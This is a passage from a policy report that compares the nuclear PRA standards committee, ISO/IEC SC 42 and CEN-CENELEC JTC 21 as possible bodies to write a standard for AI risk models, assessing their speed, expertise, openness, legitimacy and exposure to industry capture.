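The first edition covered only accidents that begin inside a plant running at full power, and left out fires. It dealt mainly with "Level 1", the chance of damage to the reactor core, and with a limited part of "Level 2", the release of radioactive material. In her March 1999 speech, Jackson looked forward to a draft of the missing parts within a year. ANS took on much of this work, and the advisers told the NRC that by 2002 it had a draft on external events such as earthquakes and was writing another on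 fire. The societies published a combined standard in 2008. They later merged their committees into the Joint Committee on Nuclear Risk Management because, according to Marc's *ANS & ASME form Joint Risk Management Standards Committee*, the industry and the regulator wanted the same language, format and level of detail throughout.

Some of the parts Jackson asked for took a quarter of a century. The American Nuclear Society's report on its 2025 standards work dates the full Level 2 standard to 2024. The standard for low-power and shutdown operation was still a trial version, with a ballot planned for 2026. The standard for Level 3, which estimates the harm to people and property outside the plant, was approved in 2025, after a trial version in 2017. An AI risk model whose final output is an estimate of deaths or dollar losses goes as far as a Level 3 assessment, so anyone writing one would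 be starting with one of the last parts the nuclear committee finished.

Revisions have been slow too. The committee issued updates in 2009 and 2013 and replaced the whole text in 2022. The 2024 edition makes only small corrections. The NRC's endorsements lag further behind. When the NRC last revised its endorsement, in December 2020, it still used the 2009 text, and in March 2025 it was only planning to endorse the 2022 edition. This delay is tolerable for nuclear plants because their pumps and valves change little in 15 years. An AI standard endorsed on that schedule would describe evidence from systems that are no longer used.

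The committee does have faster options. It can publish a "case", a short text that adds to or changes a standard between editions, and it used one to release new earthquake requirements before the 2022 edition was ready. It can also issue a standard for trial use and revise it after hearing from users. Endorsement can be fairly quick too. ASME and ANS issued a standard for advanced reactors in February 2021, and the NRC endorsed it for trial use 13 months later. However, NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026) shows that the endorsement was still only for trial use this August.

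### Who sits on the committee

The roster for December 2024 lists 35 members. Seven work for utilities or the industry's research and trade bodies, and seven for companies that design or supply reactors. Four work for national laboratories, two for universities, one for the NRC and one for the US Army. Most of the other thirteen are consultants or experts with no listed employer. No member works for a consumer, environmental or other public-interest group.

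Under its operating guide, the ASME/ANS Joint Committee on Nuclear Risk Management (2023) may not fill more than one-third of its seats from any one of eight ANS interest categories. Owners, vendors and engineering firms are separate categories, so together they could still hold 33 of the 35 seats, with 11 each. None of the eight categories is for public-interest groups. Someone from the Union of Concerned Scientists would fit poorly, since the "individuals" category is for nationally recognised experts whom no listed organisation pays. ASME's own list, which the committee also applies, has a category for employees and unions, but the committee does not use that category. If a committee on AI risk models counted developers, cloud companies and chip makers as three separate interests, the AI industry could dominate it in the same way.

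A working group drafts a new text, which goes to a subcommittee and then to a ballot of the full committee under ANSI's usual rules on objections and public comment. The ANS standards board then receives the vote count, the unresolved objections with the drafters' answers, and the public comments, and certifies the result before ANSI approves it. The Level 2 working group, for example, met weekly for several years to resolve comments and prepare its draft. The committee approved the text in April 2023, and ANSI approved it 13 months later.

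NRC staff take part as ordinary members, with one seat and an alternate on the main committee and more people in the groups below it. The NRC also gives ANS grants, mainly to cover travel for participants who have no other support. Its staff may be losing some freedom to object, though. *Codes and Standards Enhancements*, a set of NRC slides by Araguas on speeding up the agency's use of standards, lists "higher scrutiny on negative votes" among the planned changes. The NRC's objections rescued the standard in 2000, so a similar arrangement for AI should let the regulator's staff feel free to vote no.

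### How the regulator uses the standard

The NRC endorses the standard through Regulatory Guide 1.200, which it first issued for trial use as *An Approach for Determining the Technical Adequacy of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results* (2004). NRC staff review the standard's requirements and either record no objection or take an exception, describing the problem and proposing a fix. The NRC can therefore endorse the standard without accepting a weak requirement in it.

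Suppose a utility wants permission to keep an emergency diesel generator out of service for longer. It builds its PRA to the endorsed standard, and independent peer reviewers check the PRA against that standard's requirements, following guidance that NEI wrote and the NRC endorsed. The utility submits its request with the documentation the guide calls for. NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program* explains that the agency's staff can then skip an in-depth review of the whole model and concentrate on its key assumptions and the weaknesses the peer reviewers found. The parts of the PRA unrelated to the generator matter less for this request.

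In *Proposed Final ASME Standard for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2000), the NRC's advisers warned that PRAs of widely varying quality could meet the draft standard, and that an argument for accepting one simply because it did so "would not be valid". Drouin considered peer review essential because a PRA standard could never prescribe every method. The staff had criticised draft 12 for treating this review as a check of the calculations, when reviewers needed to judge whether the assumptions were appropriate. An auditor of a company's AI risk model would likewise need to judge its assumptions as well as check its arithmetic.

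The nuclear arrangement combines a consensus standard from the professional societies, peer-review guidance from the industry, and an endorsement from the government. A sponsor who copied only the standard would have no reviewers to check whether anyone has met it and no official to whom the result matters.

### The precedent on the five tests

**Speed** is this route's weakest point. If a society started in January 2027 and kept to ASME's original pace, it would publish a first draft in February 2028 and a first edition in April 2031, and a regulator would endorse the standard for trial use in February 2033. The draft date is encouraging because it falls only slightly after 2027, the year in which AI auditors most need something independent to cite. A team that agreed on its objectives before writing could probably finish the draft in less than 13 months.

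The committee's expertise is hard to fault. *ANS Standards Committee publishes joint ASME/ANS standard* (2024), which announced the current edition, reports that the joint committee and its groups include more than 200 professionals from four continents. Several have decades of experience with the standard. Apostolakis, who questioned draft 12 as an NRC adviser in 2000, was on the 2024 roster, as were Karl Fleming and Robert Budnitz of the original project team.

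It does much worse on openness to civil society. The committee expects members to attend at least 75% of its meetings and vote in at least 75% of its ballots. In 2025 it held two four-day meetings, with the option of joining online. Outsiders also had trouble seeing the models. Lochbaum's group had to use older studies because the owners' newer ones were not public, as he explained to the NRC's advisers after critics faulted the group for relying on old data. The Commission responded later that month with an instruction to make as much information on PRAs public as possible (Vietti-Cook, 2000, *Staff Requirements*). Even if the committee writing an AI standard were fully open, the public might still be unable to read any of the risk models.

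Most of the joint committee's members are American, and the standard gets its practical force from the NRC. International legitimacy was never the main aim. An equivalent for AI would also be weighted toward the US, and in the EU it would count only as evidence.

The evidence on industry capture is mixed. Westinghouse, a reactor supplier, has only three of the 35 seats, but its employees also chair the subcommittee in charge of the PRA standards and the working groups for Level 1 and Level 2. An NRC letter of January 2001 lists Simard, who chaired the original project team, at NEI, the trade association whose peer-review guide the new standard had to accommodate. His team's second draft was looser than its first in ways that suited plant owners. ASME knows the danger, having lost the Hydrolevel case in the US Supreme Court in 1982 over volunteers who misused its authority against a competitor.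 But it was the NRC's technical staff who caught the problem in draft 12, not anyone applying the published rules on committee balance. The staff could do so because they had their own PRA experts and the power to say no.

### What nuclear power had that AI lacks

The most important factor in the ASME precedent was that the NRC wanted the standard, gave its staff time to work on it and told the industry it would use the result. Several organizations could play that role for AI, but none has asked a professional society for anything comparable.

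Utilities also stood to gain, because a plant owner with an acceptable PRA could ask for longer repair times or less burdensome treatment of equipment that mattered little for safety, and get a faster answer. A frontier developer in California can already use whatever method it likes, so a demanding standard would burden it and give it few new freedoms. That could change if European recognition or audits under SB 813 came to depend on good risk modelling. Until then, developers' main reason to join the committee is to keep the requirements light.

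Reactors are also much easier to model than AI systems. They run for decades, many share a basic design, and their operators have databases of equipment failures and human errors. Still, the NRC's advisers pointed out that even "sister" plants often differ in the systems outside the reactor, and Lochbaum complained that no database covered design errors. Even with these gaps, reactors are easier to model because AI systems change within months and the probabilities in AI risk models come mostly from expert judgement. AI developers do face the same attackers, though. A ransomware gang can use any company's model, so a committee could define scenarios that every developer must assess, much as all reactor owners assess the loss of cooling water.

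The NRC also meant PRA to be only one part of how it protected the public. The 1995 policy, quoted in NRC's *An Approach for Determining the Technical Adequacy of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results* (2009), called for using PRA in a way that "complements the NRC's deterministic approach", meaning its fixed engineering requirements for reactors. Those requirements still applied if a PRA was wrong. Frontier AI has few comparable rules, so more depends on the risk model being right.

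The nuclear standard also excludes sabotage and terrorism. It covers pump failures and operator mistakes, but not attackers who look for the weakest point and try elsewhere if they fail. This gap matters for AI because most of the AI risk models built so far are about such attackers. A committee could borrow the nuclear rules on documentation, peer review, uncertainty and expert judgement, but it would have to write the requirements for modelling attackers almost from scratch.

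### Which society could do this for AI

| Society | ANSI-accredited developer | Relevant members | Work related to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASME | Yes | PRA specialists; engineers who validate computer models | A group on validating machine learning in engineering |
| ANS | Yes | PRA specialists | Mainly nuclear applications |
| Society for Risk Analysis | Not known as one | Risk analysts from many fields, including security | Journal articles and conference sessions |
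| Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | Not known as one | Computer scientists, including AI and security researchers | Code of ethics, policy statements, research conferences |
| Actuarial Standards Board | No; it uses the profession's own procedure | Actuaries | A general modelling standard that covers AI models actuaries use |

Of these, ASME has the best claim to run the procedure. Besides the nuclear standard, it published V&V 40 in 2018, a standard for judging whether a computer model of a medical device is credible enough to rely on, which the Food and Drug Administration recognises. Under V&V 40, the evidence a modeller needs grows with the model's influence on the decision and with the harm a wrong decision could do. An AI standard would have to define technical adequacy in a very similar way. ASME's weakness is that few of its members have ever tested a frontier AI system,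 and developers may doubt that mechanical engineers have relevant expertise. ANS would bring much the same strengths with a narrower membership. The Joint Committee on Nuclear Risk Management couldn't write the standard itself, because its charter is limited to nuclear facilities, fuel and waste. But the charter does allow it to review the risk-related parts of other organisations' standards on request, and an AI committee should request such a review.

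The Society for Risk Analysis is the natural source of the missing expertise on attackers. Its journal, *Risk Analysis*, published much of the debate after 2001 about whether PRA works against terrorists who adapt to defences. The society has published a glossary and a statement of principles, but it does not normally run ballots or hear appeals. It would have to win accreditation first or, more quickly, supply people to a body that already has it.

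ACM has far more members who understand AI than ASME does, and under its code of ethics, computing professionals should evaluate the risks of their systems thoroughly and take extraordinary care with machine learning. But the code is far from being a standard for estimating probabilities. ACM would be a good place to recruit reviewers, but letting its members vote on the standard would be risky because many of its AI specialists work for the developers.

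The most interesting comparison is with US actuaries, who already have a general standard for models. Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56, in effect since October 2020, applies to actuaries who design, choose, use or review a model. They should make sure the model suits its intended purpose, understand its important limitations, take reasonable steps to reduce the risk that it misleads, and disclose what a reader needs to know. A companion standard covers catastrophe models, which actuaries often use without knowing enough seismology or meteorology to build them. Much of this would apply to AI risk models almost word for word.

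The actuarial standard's legal mechanism would not transfer to AI risk modelling. The standard binds individuals who have accepted a professional code and can face discipline for breaking it, whereas anyone can call themselves an AI risk modeller. The standard also leaves a lot to professional judgement. An actuary would have to defend the assumption that the four steps of the ransomware attack were independent, but the standard has no specific test for independence. The Actuarial Standards Board publishes drafts for comment, but actuaries make the final decision, so the procedure lacks the balance that a US agency would look for in a consensus standard.

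The most promising arrangement is therefore a joint committee modeled on the ASME–ANS one, with ASME running the ballots and the Society for Risk Analysis nominating specialists who don't work for developers. ACM could help find technical reviewers, and the actuarial standard could be a starting point for the clauses covering purpose, limitations and disclosure. Before drafting begins, the sponsor should get at least one regulator or group of auditors to agree in writing on what they would need before they could rely on the standard. ASME's team worked without such an agreement for more than two years and had to rebuild its second draft. If no user is willing to sign one, a society could still produce a respectable document, but it would lack the check that users' requirements placed on the nuclear standard.

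## Assessing ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42

SC 42 would give other countries a vote, which a committee of American engineering societies would not. It is the shared AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and sits under JTC 1, their joint committee for information technology. It first met in April 2018 and has since published the best-known international standards on AI risk management (ISO/IEC 23894) and AI management systems (ISO/IEC 42001). A standard for AI risk models would fit its scope. Judging by its record, though, the work would take more than three years and might produce advice instead of requirements.

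### Who belongs and who votes

A country joins SC 42 through its national body, such as ANSI for the United States, SAC for China or BSI for the United Kingdom. Each national body chooses to be either a participating member, which must vote, or an observing member, which receives documents and can comment. ISO counted 31 participating and 16 observing members in December 2020. More than 35 national bodies attended the committee's twice-yearly plenary meeting in Singapore in April 2026, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026).

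Every participating country has one vote. Companies, universities and campaign groups can't vote, but they join a committee in their own country (in the US, one run by INCITS), which settles the country's position and nominates experts to the working groups that draft the text. Those experts contribute as individuals and don't have to follow their country's position until the formal ballots. International organisations can also apply for liaison status, which lets them see drafts and comment but not vote.

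### From an idea to a published standard

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary work item | Experts explore a topic and outline a document | Simple majority; lapses after three years without a formal proposal |
| New proposal | Participating members vote on the scope and type of document, usually over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of those voting, and five members willing to supply experts |
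| Working draft | A working group writes the text | Agreement within the group |
| Committee draft | National bodies send comments | Consensus, with two-thirds support as a guide in case of doubt |
| Enquiry draft | All national bodies can vote, over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft | A last vote over eight weeks, which the committee can skip if the enquiry draft needed no technical changes | Same as for the enquiry draft |

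Abstentions don't count, and neither do votes against a draft without technical reasons. These thresholds are long-standing, but a sponsor should check them before planning a ballot because ISO and IEC have merged their rulebooks into a single edition of the directives. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Newsletter No.10 (Q2 2026)* (2026) said this edition would take effect on 5 October 2026.

A draft can have a large majority in favour and still exceed the limit on votes against it. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists 25 participating countries for the parent committee's plenary in May 2026. If only those 25 voted on an enquiry draft and split 18 to 7, the draft would fail despite 72% support, because 28% of the votes were against it.

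A committee puts each new project on an 18-, 24- or 36-month track. Most proposals in the August list of new work from ISO (2026) are on the 36-month track. One standard on that track was registered on 12 August 2026 and must reach the enquiry stage by 12 August 2028, with a cancellation date one day later. Projects on the 24-month track have one year to reach that stage. The 18-month track suits a text that is nearly finished when the project starts. Committees can ask for extensions, so these deadlines are less strict than they appear.

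Two options are shorter. A technical specification needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members who vote, and skips the enquiry and final votes. ISO and IEC intend technical specifications for subjects that are still developing, and review them after three years instead of five. The fast track lets a national body or a senior liaison organisation submit a finished text directly to the enquiry vote, but someone else must write it first.

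### How long SC 42 takes in practice

The history of the committee published by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) gives the approval dates of several projects.

| Document | Type | Start | Publication | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management systems | Requirements | Approved October 2020 | December 2023 | 38 |
| ISO/IEC 23894, AI risk management | Guidance | Under way by October 2020 | February 2023 | At least 28 |
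| ISO/IEC 42006, rules for bodies that certify companies to 42001 | Requirements | Ballot agreed October 2022 | July 2025 | 33 |
| ISO/IEC TR 42106, benchmarking of AI quality | Report | Approved April 2023 | In final production, March 2026 | 35 |

The figure for 23894 is a minimum, because the project already had an editor in October 2020. The true figure is probably closer to four years. Work on 42001 also began before its official start. SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019 and approved a study justifying the project the following April. Counting from the advisory group's creation, 42001 took 50 months, almost exactly as long as the first edition of ASME's nuclear standard. The benchmarking report is the most discouraging case, because it took nearly three years even though it contains no requirements to dispute.

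Revisions are no quicker. SC 42 published its vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and then had to amend it to cover generative AI. In April 2024 the committee moved that amendment to the 36-month track, with publication due in October 2026 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024)). The enquiry vote on the 12-page draft closed in November 2025, and the standards seller iTeh lists the European version for March 2027 in *EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023/oprA1:2025* (2025). A standard for AI risk models would need revising far more often than a vocabulary standard.

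Suppose a sponsor gets a proposal for AI risk models onto a ballot in January 2027 and SC 42 approves it in April. If the standard took as long as ISO/IEC 42001, it would appear in June 2030, ten months before ASME would finish at its original pace. A technical specification that kept to the 24-month track would appear in April 2029. Both would come too late for the auditors who start work under the White House accord in 2027. The auditors might not see a draft that year either, because ISO drafts, unlike ASME's, normally circulate only among committee members until the enquiry vote. National bodies can make exceptions, as India's did when it put an early draft of SC 42's guidance on generative AI risks on its website.

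### What the published standards ask of a risk estimate

ISO/IEC 23894 follows ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, clause by clause and adds advice specific to AI. OECD's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management (ISO/IEC 23894)* (2026) summarises it as guidance that any organisation can customise, with annexes on common AI objectives, sources of risk and a sample mapping of risk management onto an AI system's life cycle. To estimate a risk, an organisation should consider the consequences for itself, individuals and society, and then judge how likely they are. It can express likelihood in words or numbers, as long as the scale matches the criteria it has set.

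One developer could therefore follow 23894 by rating the ransomware attack from the opening section "medium likelihood, high impact", and another could follow it by calculating expected damage of $54 million a year. The guidance would not help a reader compare the two results, or tell whether the second developer was right to treat the four steps of the attack as independent. It has none of the rules on scenarios, evidence, expert judgement and review that a standard for technical adequacy would need. These omissions make sense in a document meant for every organisation that uses AI, including a retailer with a chatbot.

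ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter in form because it contains requirements that independent certifiers audit companies against. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, so at least one frontier developer has accepted outside audits against an SC 42 text. A certified company must have a risk assessment process designed to give consistent, valid and comparable results, and must keep records of it. But the company designs the process and compares only its own assessments over time. An auditor could therefore certify a developer whose risk model consistently ignored dependence between steps.

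### The nearest work under way

The closest project to AI risk models is ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing text-to-text generative AI systems. Singapore proposed it, drawing on the testing tools of its Infocomm Media Development Authority, and Britain's national standards body, BSI, published the proposal for comment. *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* says that testing methods are fragmented and that developers increasingly want a standard. It covers benchmarking, where testers score a system against fixed criteria, and red teaming. The red teaming is limited to attacks through prompts, so the document will leave out techniques such as poisoning a model's training data.

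Such a standard could improve the inputs to a risk model. In the ransomware example, the 0.45 chance of getting into the network depends partly on how well an AI system does in hacking tests, and two developers' results would be easier to compare if they ran and reported those tests in the same way. The standard would still not cover how to convert a test score into a probability. The proposal is also for a "qualitative, objective-driven specification" that excludes details such as a minimum number of prompts, so two developers could both comply after very different amounts of testing.

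ISO lists 42119-8 as a technical specification, although news reports from the Singapore plenary called it a proposed international standard. Voting on the proposal closed on 10 June 2025, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a page from the Serbian national body, ISS. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German body, DIN, lists the work as starting on 12 September 2025 in a group that SC 42 shares with JTC 1's software engineering committee. In June 2026, ISO still had 42119-8 at stage 20.00, the code for a newly registered project, and a working group had a draft.

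The other relevant project is a preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. It is led by James Gealy, who also edits 42119-8. He is at SaferAI, the non-profit that developed the cyber risk models described earlier. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), the page for a podcast recorded in May, describes the item as new. The item apparently did not go to a ballot that summer, since ISO's lists of new work for June and August include no proposal from SC 42. The committee's autumn plenary was due in Montréal on 26–30 October 2026, and no decision from it on either project has become public.

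The preliminary item is probably a sponsor's best opportunity in SC 42. Its scope is still unsettled, and the experts working on it could propose a separate part on risk models. Once a formal proposal passes, the scope becomes much harder to change. ISO's calendar provisionally lists the next plenaries in Brazil in April 2027 and Portugal in October 2027, so a sponsor aiming for the April meeting has about four months to find supporters.

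### Whether the right experts are in the room

SC 42 has plenty of people. Standards Australia expected more than 180 experts at the October 2025 plenary, and more than 250 attended in Singapore. Construction World's *India Hosts ISO-IEC Meet, Pushes for Global AI Standards Leadership* reported over 350 at the earlier plenary in New Delhi. But these figures come from hosts and the press, and they don't show how many of those people have built a risk model. The committee's work ranges from data quality to computing hardware, so most of its experts have no reason to know how to question specialists about the odds of a cyberattack.

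Gealy is an obvious exception. He spent fifteen years testing and operating spacecraft at Northrop Grumman and Airbus, and his employer, SaferAI, builds the kind of risk model the standard would govern. This also calls for some caution, because SaferAI has its own method and an editor could favour it without meaning to. A project that relies this heavily on one person could also stall if he changed jobs.

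SC 42 could bring in more specialists through a joint working group. It already runs one with IEC's functional safety committee, for AI in equipment where a failure could hurt someone, and another with ISO's committee on language. The natural partners for risk models would be ISO's risk management committee and IEC's dependability committee, which are jointly responsible for IEC 31010, a catalogue of risk assessment techniques that includes the event trees and fault trees used in nuclear PRA. A joint group would need both sides' approval, which takes time, but it would let specialists in accident sequences work directly with AI experts.

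### One vote per country

International legitimacy is the main reason to choose SC 42. Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, and experts from both countries negotiate the same texts in SC 42. It is the only body compared here that gives both countries' national bodies an equal vote. WTO rules would favour an SC 42 text, and CEN and CENELEC could adopt it in Europe. A country with no frontier developer could also cite the standard without seeming to import American or Chinese policy.

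Each country has one vote, and ten of the 25 countries on JTC 1's list for May 2026 belong to the European Union. If only those 25 voted on an enquiry draft, the ten could block it, while the United States and China together could not. American officials may be reluctant to rely on a text that the two countries with most of the developers could not stop. But no developer's home country could weaken the standard by threatening to veto it alone.

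Influence also depends on who runs the committee and drafts its texts. In November 2024, the chair and the committee manager were both American. Of the 13 people leading working groups, 11 came from Europe, North America, Japan or Australia, one from China and one from South Africa. JTC 1's membership list for May 2026 includes two African countries, Nigeria and South Africa, and one Latin American country, Brazil, with Peru as an observer. ISO's cheaper membership classes for countries with small economies carry no vote on standards. The hosts of the Singapore plenary ran workshops for Southeast Asian countries on using AI standards, but workshops don't fund an engineer's time on three years of drafting calls.

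China can pay for many people to take part in standards work. SESEC (2026), a project that follows Chinese standardisation for Europe's standards bodies, reports that China's national counterpart to SC 42 gathered more than 400 representatives for three days and 12 working group meetings in December 2025. That is more people than attended the whole international plenary in Singapore. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) gives the Chinese regulator's own count and doesn't define "leading". Of the 78 standards, 49 are for particular sectors such as smart cities, so many of the 78 probably come from committees other than SC 42. Still, the other 29 cover common subjects such as data governance and security, and a country that drafts that many texts has far more influence than its single vote implies.

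Unlike a vocabulary standard, a standard for AI risk models would also have to deal with sensitive evidence. American and Chinese experts won't share with each other the best evidence about whether an AI system can help someone attack a power grid. They could still agree on method, for instance that modellers must test their assumption of independence, without revealing how any real attack works. Worked examples would have to use fictional figures or old incidents. This would make them less realistic, and the drafters might miss problems that only show up in classified or unpublished tests.

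### Getting in, and reading the result

A civil society group's access to SC 42 depends on where it is based. Each national body sets its own rules and fees, so joining may be easy in one country and expensive in another. A group that joins may still fail to persuade its national committee before the international debate begins. Groups with liaison status can take part without going through a national committee, but liaison with the whole of SC 42 is open only to international or broadly regional organisations. A rights group that works in one country would not qualify. In November 2024, SC 42 had more than 80 liaisons, of which 19 were of this kind. Most of the rest were with other ISO and IEC committees. The outside organisations it had admitted included UNESCO and Small Business Standards, a European association.

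A small organisation can still have considerable influence. An employee of SaferAI, a French non-profit, edits one SC 42 document and is shaping another. Few groups can afford to do the same, because the plenaries from October 2025 to October 2027 are in Australia, Singapore, Canada, Brazil and Portugal. Experts can often join online, but much of the bargaining happens between sessions.

People who don't take part in SC 42's work have to buy its standards. ISO and its national members depend on income from selling standards, and resellers charge even for drafts, such as the 12-page amendment on generative AI. Charging for access would weaken a standard for AI risk models in particular, because if a developer in California published a framework promising to follow it, a journalist or a victim's lawyer would have to buy the standard to find out what the developer had promised. ISO does make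 exceptions, and in April 2023 SC 42 backed a request to make its vocabulary standard free. A sponsor should ask for the same commitment at the start, when the committee still wants the sponsor's help.

### How exposed SC 42 is to industry capture

Developers' influence in SC 42 is hard to measure. The committee's public page lists working group leaders by name and country but not by employer, and it publishes no roster of experts by employer. ISO leaves the balance of interests to each national body, so no rule like ANSI's one-third limit applies to the international committee as a whole. A multinational company can have employees on several countries' national committees, and each country votes separately.

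Amazon Web Services and Microsoft helped pay for SC 42's October 2025 plenary in Australia, alongside a university institute and Sydney's convention bureau. Paying for a meeting is very different from drafting a standard, and hosts of large meetings often need sponsors. But both companies sell access to frontier models, and no public information shows how many of the experts at the plenary worked for them. If the sponsor of a risk-model standard chooses SC 42, it should ask the working group to publish its members' employers and funders, and should treat a refusal as a reason to look elsewhere.

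### Whether so many countries can agree on requirements

Critics of this route argue that dozens of countries will accept a text only if it is vague, and SC 42's record on risk gives them plenty of support. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance, as is the committee's draft on generative AI, *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, which appears to be the guideline that Xinhua credits China with developing jointly with other countries. The proposal for 42119-8 avoids numbers. The committee also works by near-unanimity. At its plenaries in April and October 2024, it passed every resolution unanimously unless the minutes noted otherwise (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024)). It will therefore tend to soften a clause rather than outvote the members who object to it.

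The voting rules don't require this, however, and SC 42 has written requirements before. ISO/IEC 42001 and the companion standard for its certifiers both contain many. In functional safety, the committee started with a descriptive report, approving the project in April 2020, and three years later opened a ballot on a separate document of requirements. A standard for risk models could develop in the same way, though writing two documents one after the other would take until well into the 2030s.

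A requirement can be strict without containing a number. For example, a standard could require companies to recalculate the result with dependent steps. Minimum numbers of prompts would go out of date within a year or two anyway. The main difficulty is that a clause on dependence would raise some companies' risk estimates, whereas SC 42's existing requirements concern how a company organises itself, which almost every member can accept. Employees of the affected companies will argue for "should" instead of "shall" in every national committee they sit on.

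A sponsor can settle part of this argument early, because the new proposal states whether the document will contain requirements or guidance, and national bodies vote on it before drafting begins. If a proposal for requirements fails, the sponsor will have lost about three months and can take the text to another body. If the sponsor accepts guidance to get the votes, the committee could spend three years writing a document that largely repeats ISO/IEC 23894.

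## Assessing CEN-CENELEC JTC 21

JTC 21, the AI committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, writes harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems. If its members won't agree on requirements for these standards, it can't settle for guidance as SC 42 can, because the European Commission will only cite a text that companies can comply with and authorities can check. JTC 21 finished its first harmonised standard in July 2026, more than a year late. The Commission has not asked it for a standard on frontier models, but its work on high-risk systems is the best available evidence of how writing one would go.

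### From the Commission's request to a cited standard

The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its request for AI standards, M/593, on 22 May 2023 (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). The AI Act was then still a proposal. In 2025 an amended request, M/613, replaced it and limited the work to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The two organisations must report on progress every six months, including on how they have helped small companies and public-interest groups take part.

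CEN and CENELEC have members in the 27 EU states and seven neighbouring countries, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye. Each member can send a delegation to JTC 21 and nominate experts to its five working groups, which write the drafts. Each draft then goes to a public enquiry, in which national bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment. Anyone in a member country can comment through the national body without joining it. A second, formal vote normally follows, and every member must then adopt the approved text unchanged as a national standard.

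Votes are weighted by population. A draft needs the support of at least 55% of the members voting, and the countries of those supporting it must hold at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. If only the 27 EU members voted, Germany and France, which have about a third of the EU's people, would together fall just short of being able to block a draft, but they could block it with the Netherlands. Small countries therefore have less power than in SC 42.

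The European Commission takes part in JTC 21's work throughout. Its reply of 12 February 2026 to a European Ombudsman inquiry lists seven officials who attend as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail in the requirements and with how the standards fitted together. Later that year they told the cybersecurity drafters what their text still lacked, and the drafters rewrote it. These officials are the nearest equivalent in AI to the NRC staff who recognized that ASME's second draft was weak, because they know the subject, attend the meetings and can reject the finished standard.

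They judge drafts against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible and give objectively verifiable evidence of compliance. A clause requiring modellers to recalculate the result with dependent steps would pass easily. Clauses on expert judgement would be less likely to pass, since a second panel would probably give different probabilities for the same attack. Requirements should also concern the product and not the company's competence or resources, which could rule out a clause on who is qualified to estimate a probability. The Commission evidently applies this criterion flexibly, because the first standard it cited is mostly about how a company organises itself.

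### How the deadline slipped

M/593 gave CEN and CENELEC until 30 April 2025, and the deadline later moved to August. They then announced they would need until 2026. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, attributes the delay to the number and complexity of the standards, limited resources, one of the largest and most diverse committees in European standardisation, and a request for standards in areas with no established state of the art. The last reason would apply even more to frontier risk models.

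In autumn 2025 the Technical Boards, which oversee the work of CEN and CENELEC, stepped in twice. On 30 September they paused new proposals outside the Commission's mandate, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). In mid-October they adopted measures aimed at having the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would see these only for information and final comments. If a draft passed its enquiry vote, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote.

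Skipping the formal vote removes a safeguard. If a consumer group spotted a missing requirement during the enquiry, several countries might vote yes while asking for a correction. Under the normal procedure, the drafters would respond before the formal vote, and a country that disliked the response could vote no. Under the package, the comment waits for the next edition, and in the meantime companies could follow the flawed text and have the presumption of conformity. Using a drafting group raises a similar concern, because committee members outside it get a nearly finished text with little time to change it. CEN and CENELEC say that they consulted public-interest organisations first and that the measures are exceptional and temporary.

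Catalogue records for CEN-CENELEC's drafts, including *prEN 18286* (2026), *AI Risk Management*, *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*, show how late each one was. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Standard | Enquiry due | Enquiry began | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | September 2025 | 30 October 2025 | Published in July, cited in October |
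| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | August 2025 | 7 May 2026 | Publication forecast for January 2027 |
| prEN 18228, risk management | February 2025 | 7 May 2026 | Publication forecast for March 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1, logging, transparency and human oversight | February 2025 | 28 May 2026 | Publication forecast for May 2027 |

The forecasts date from around the start of each enquiry, and they could slip again. A year ago, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) listed other drafts that were further behind. The standards on datasets and bias were not yet complete working drafts, and the dataset group was asking for more contributions.

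### The quality management standard

EN 18286 went through the process most smoothly. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, its public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, and 17 partner and liaison organisations could comment alongside the national bodies. The standard was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It went from public draft to presumption of conformity in less than a year, whereas the NRC took 22 months just to endorse ASME's published standard for trial use.

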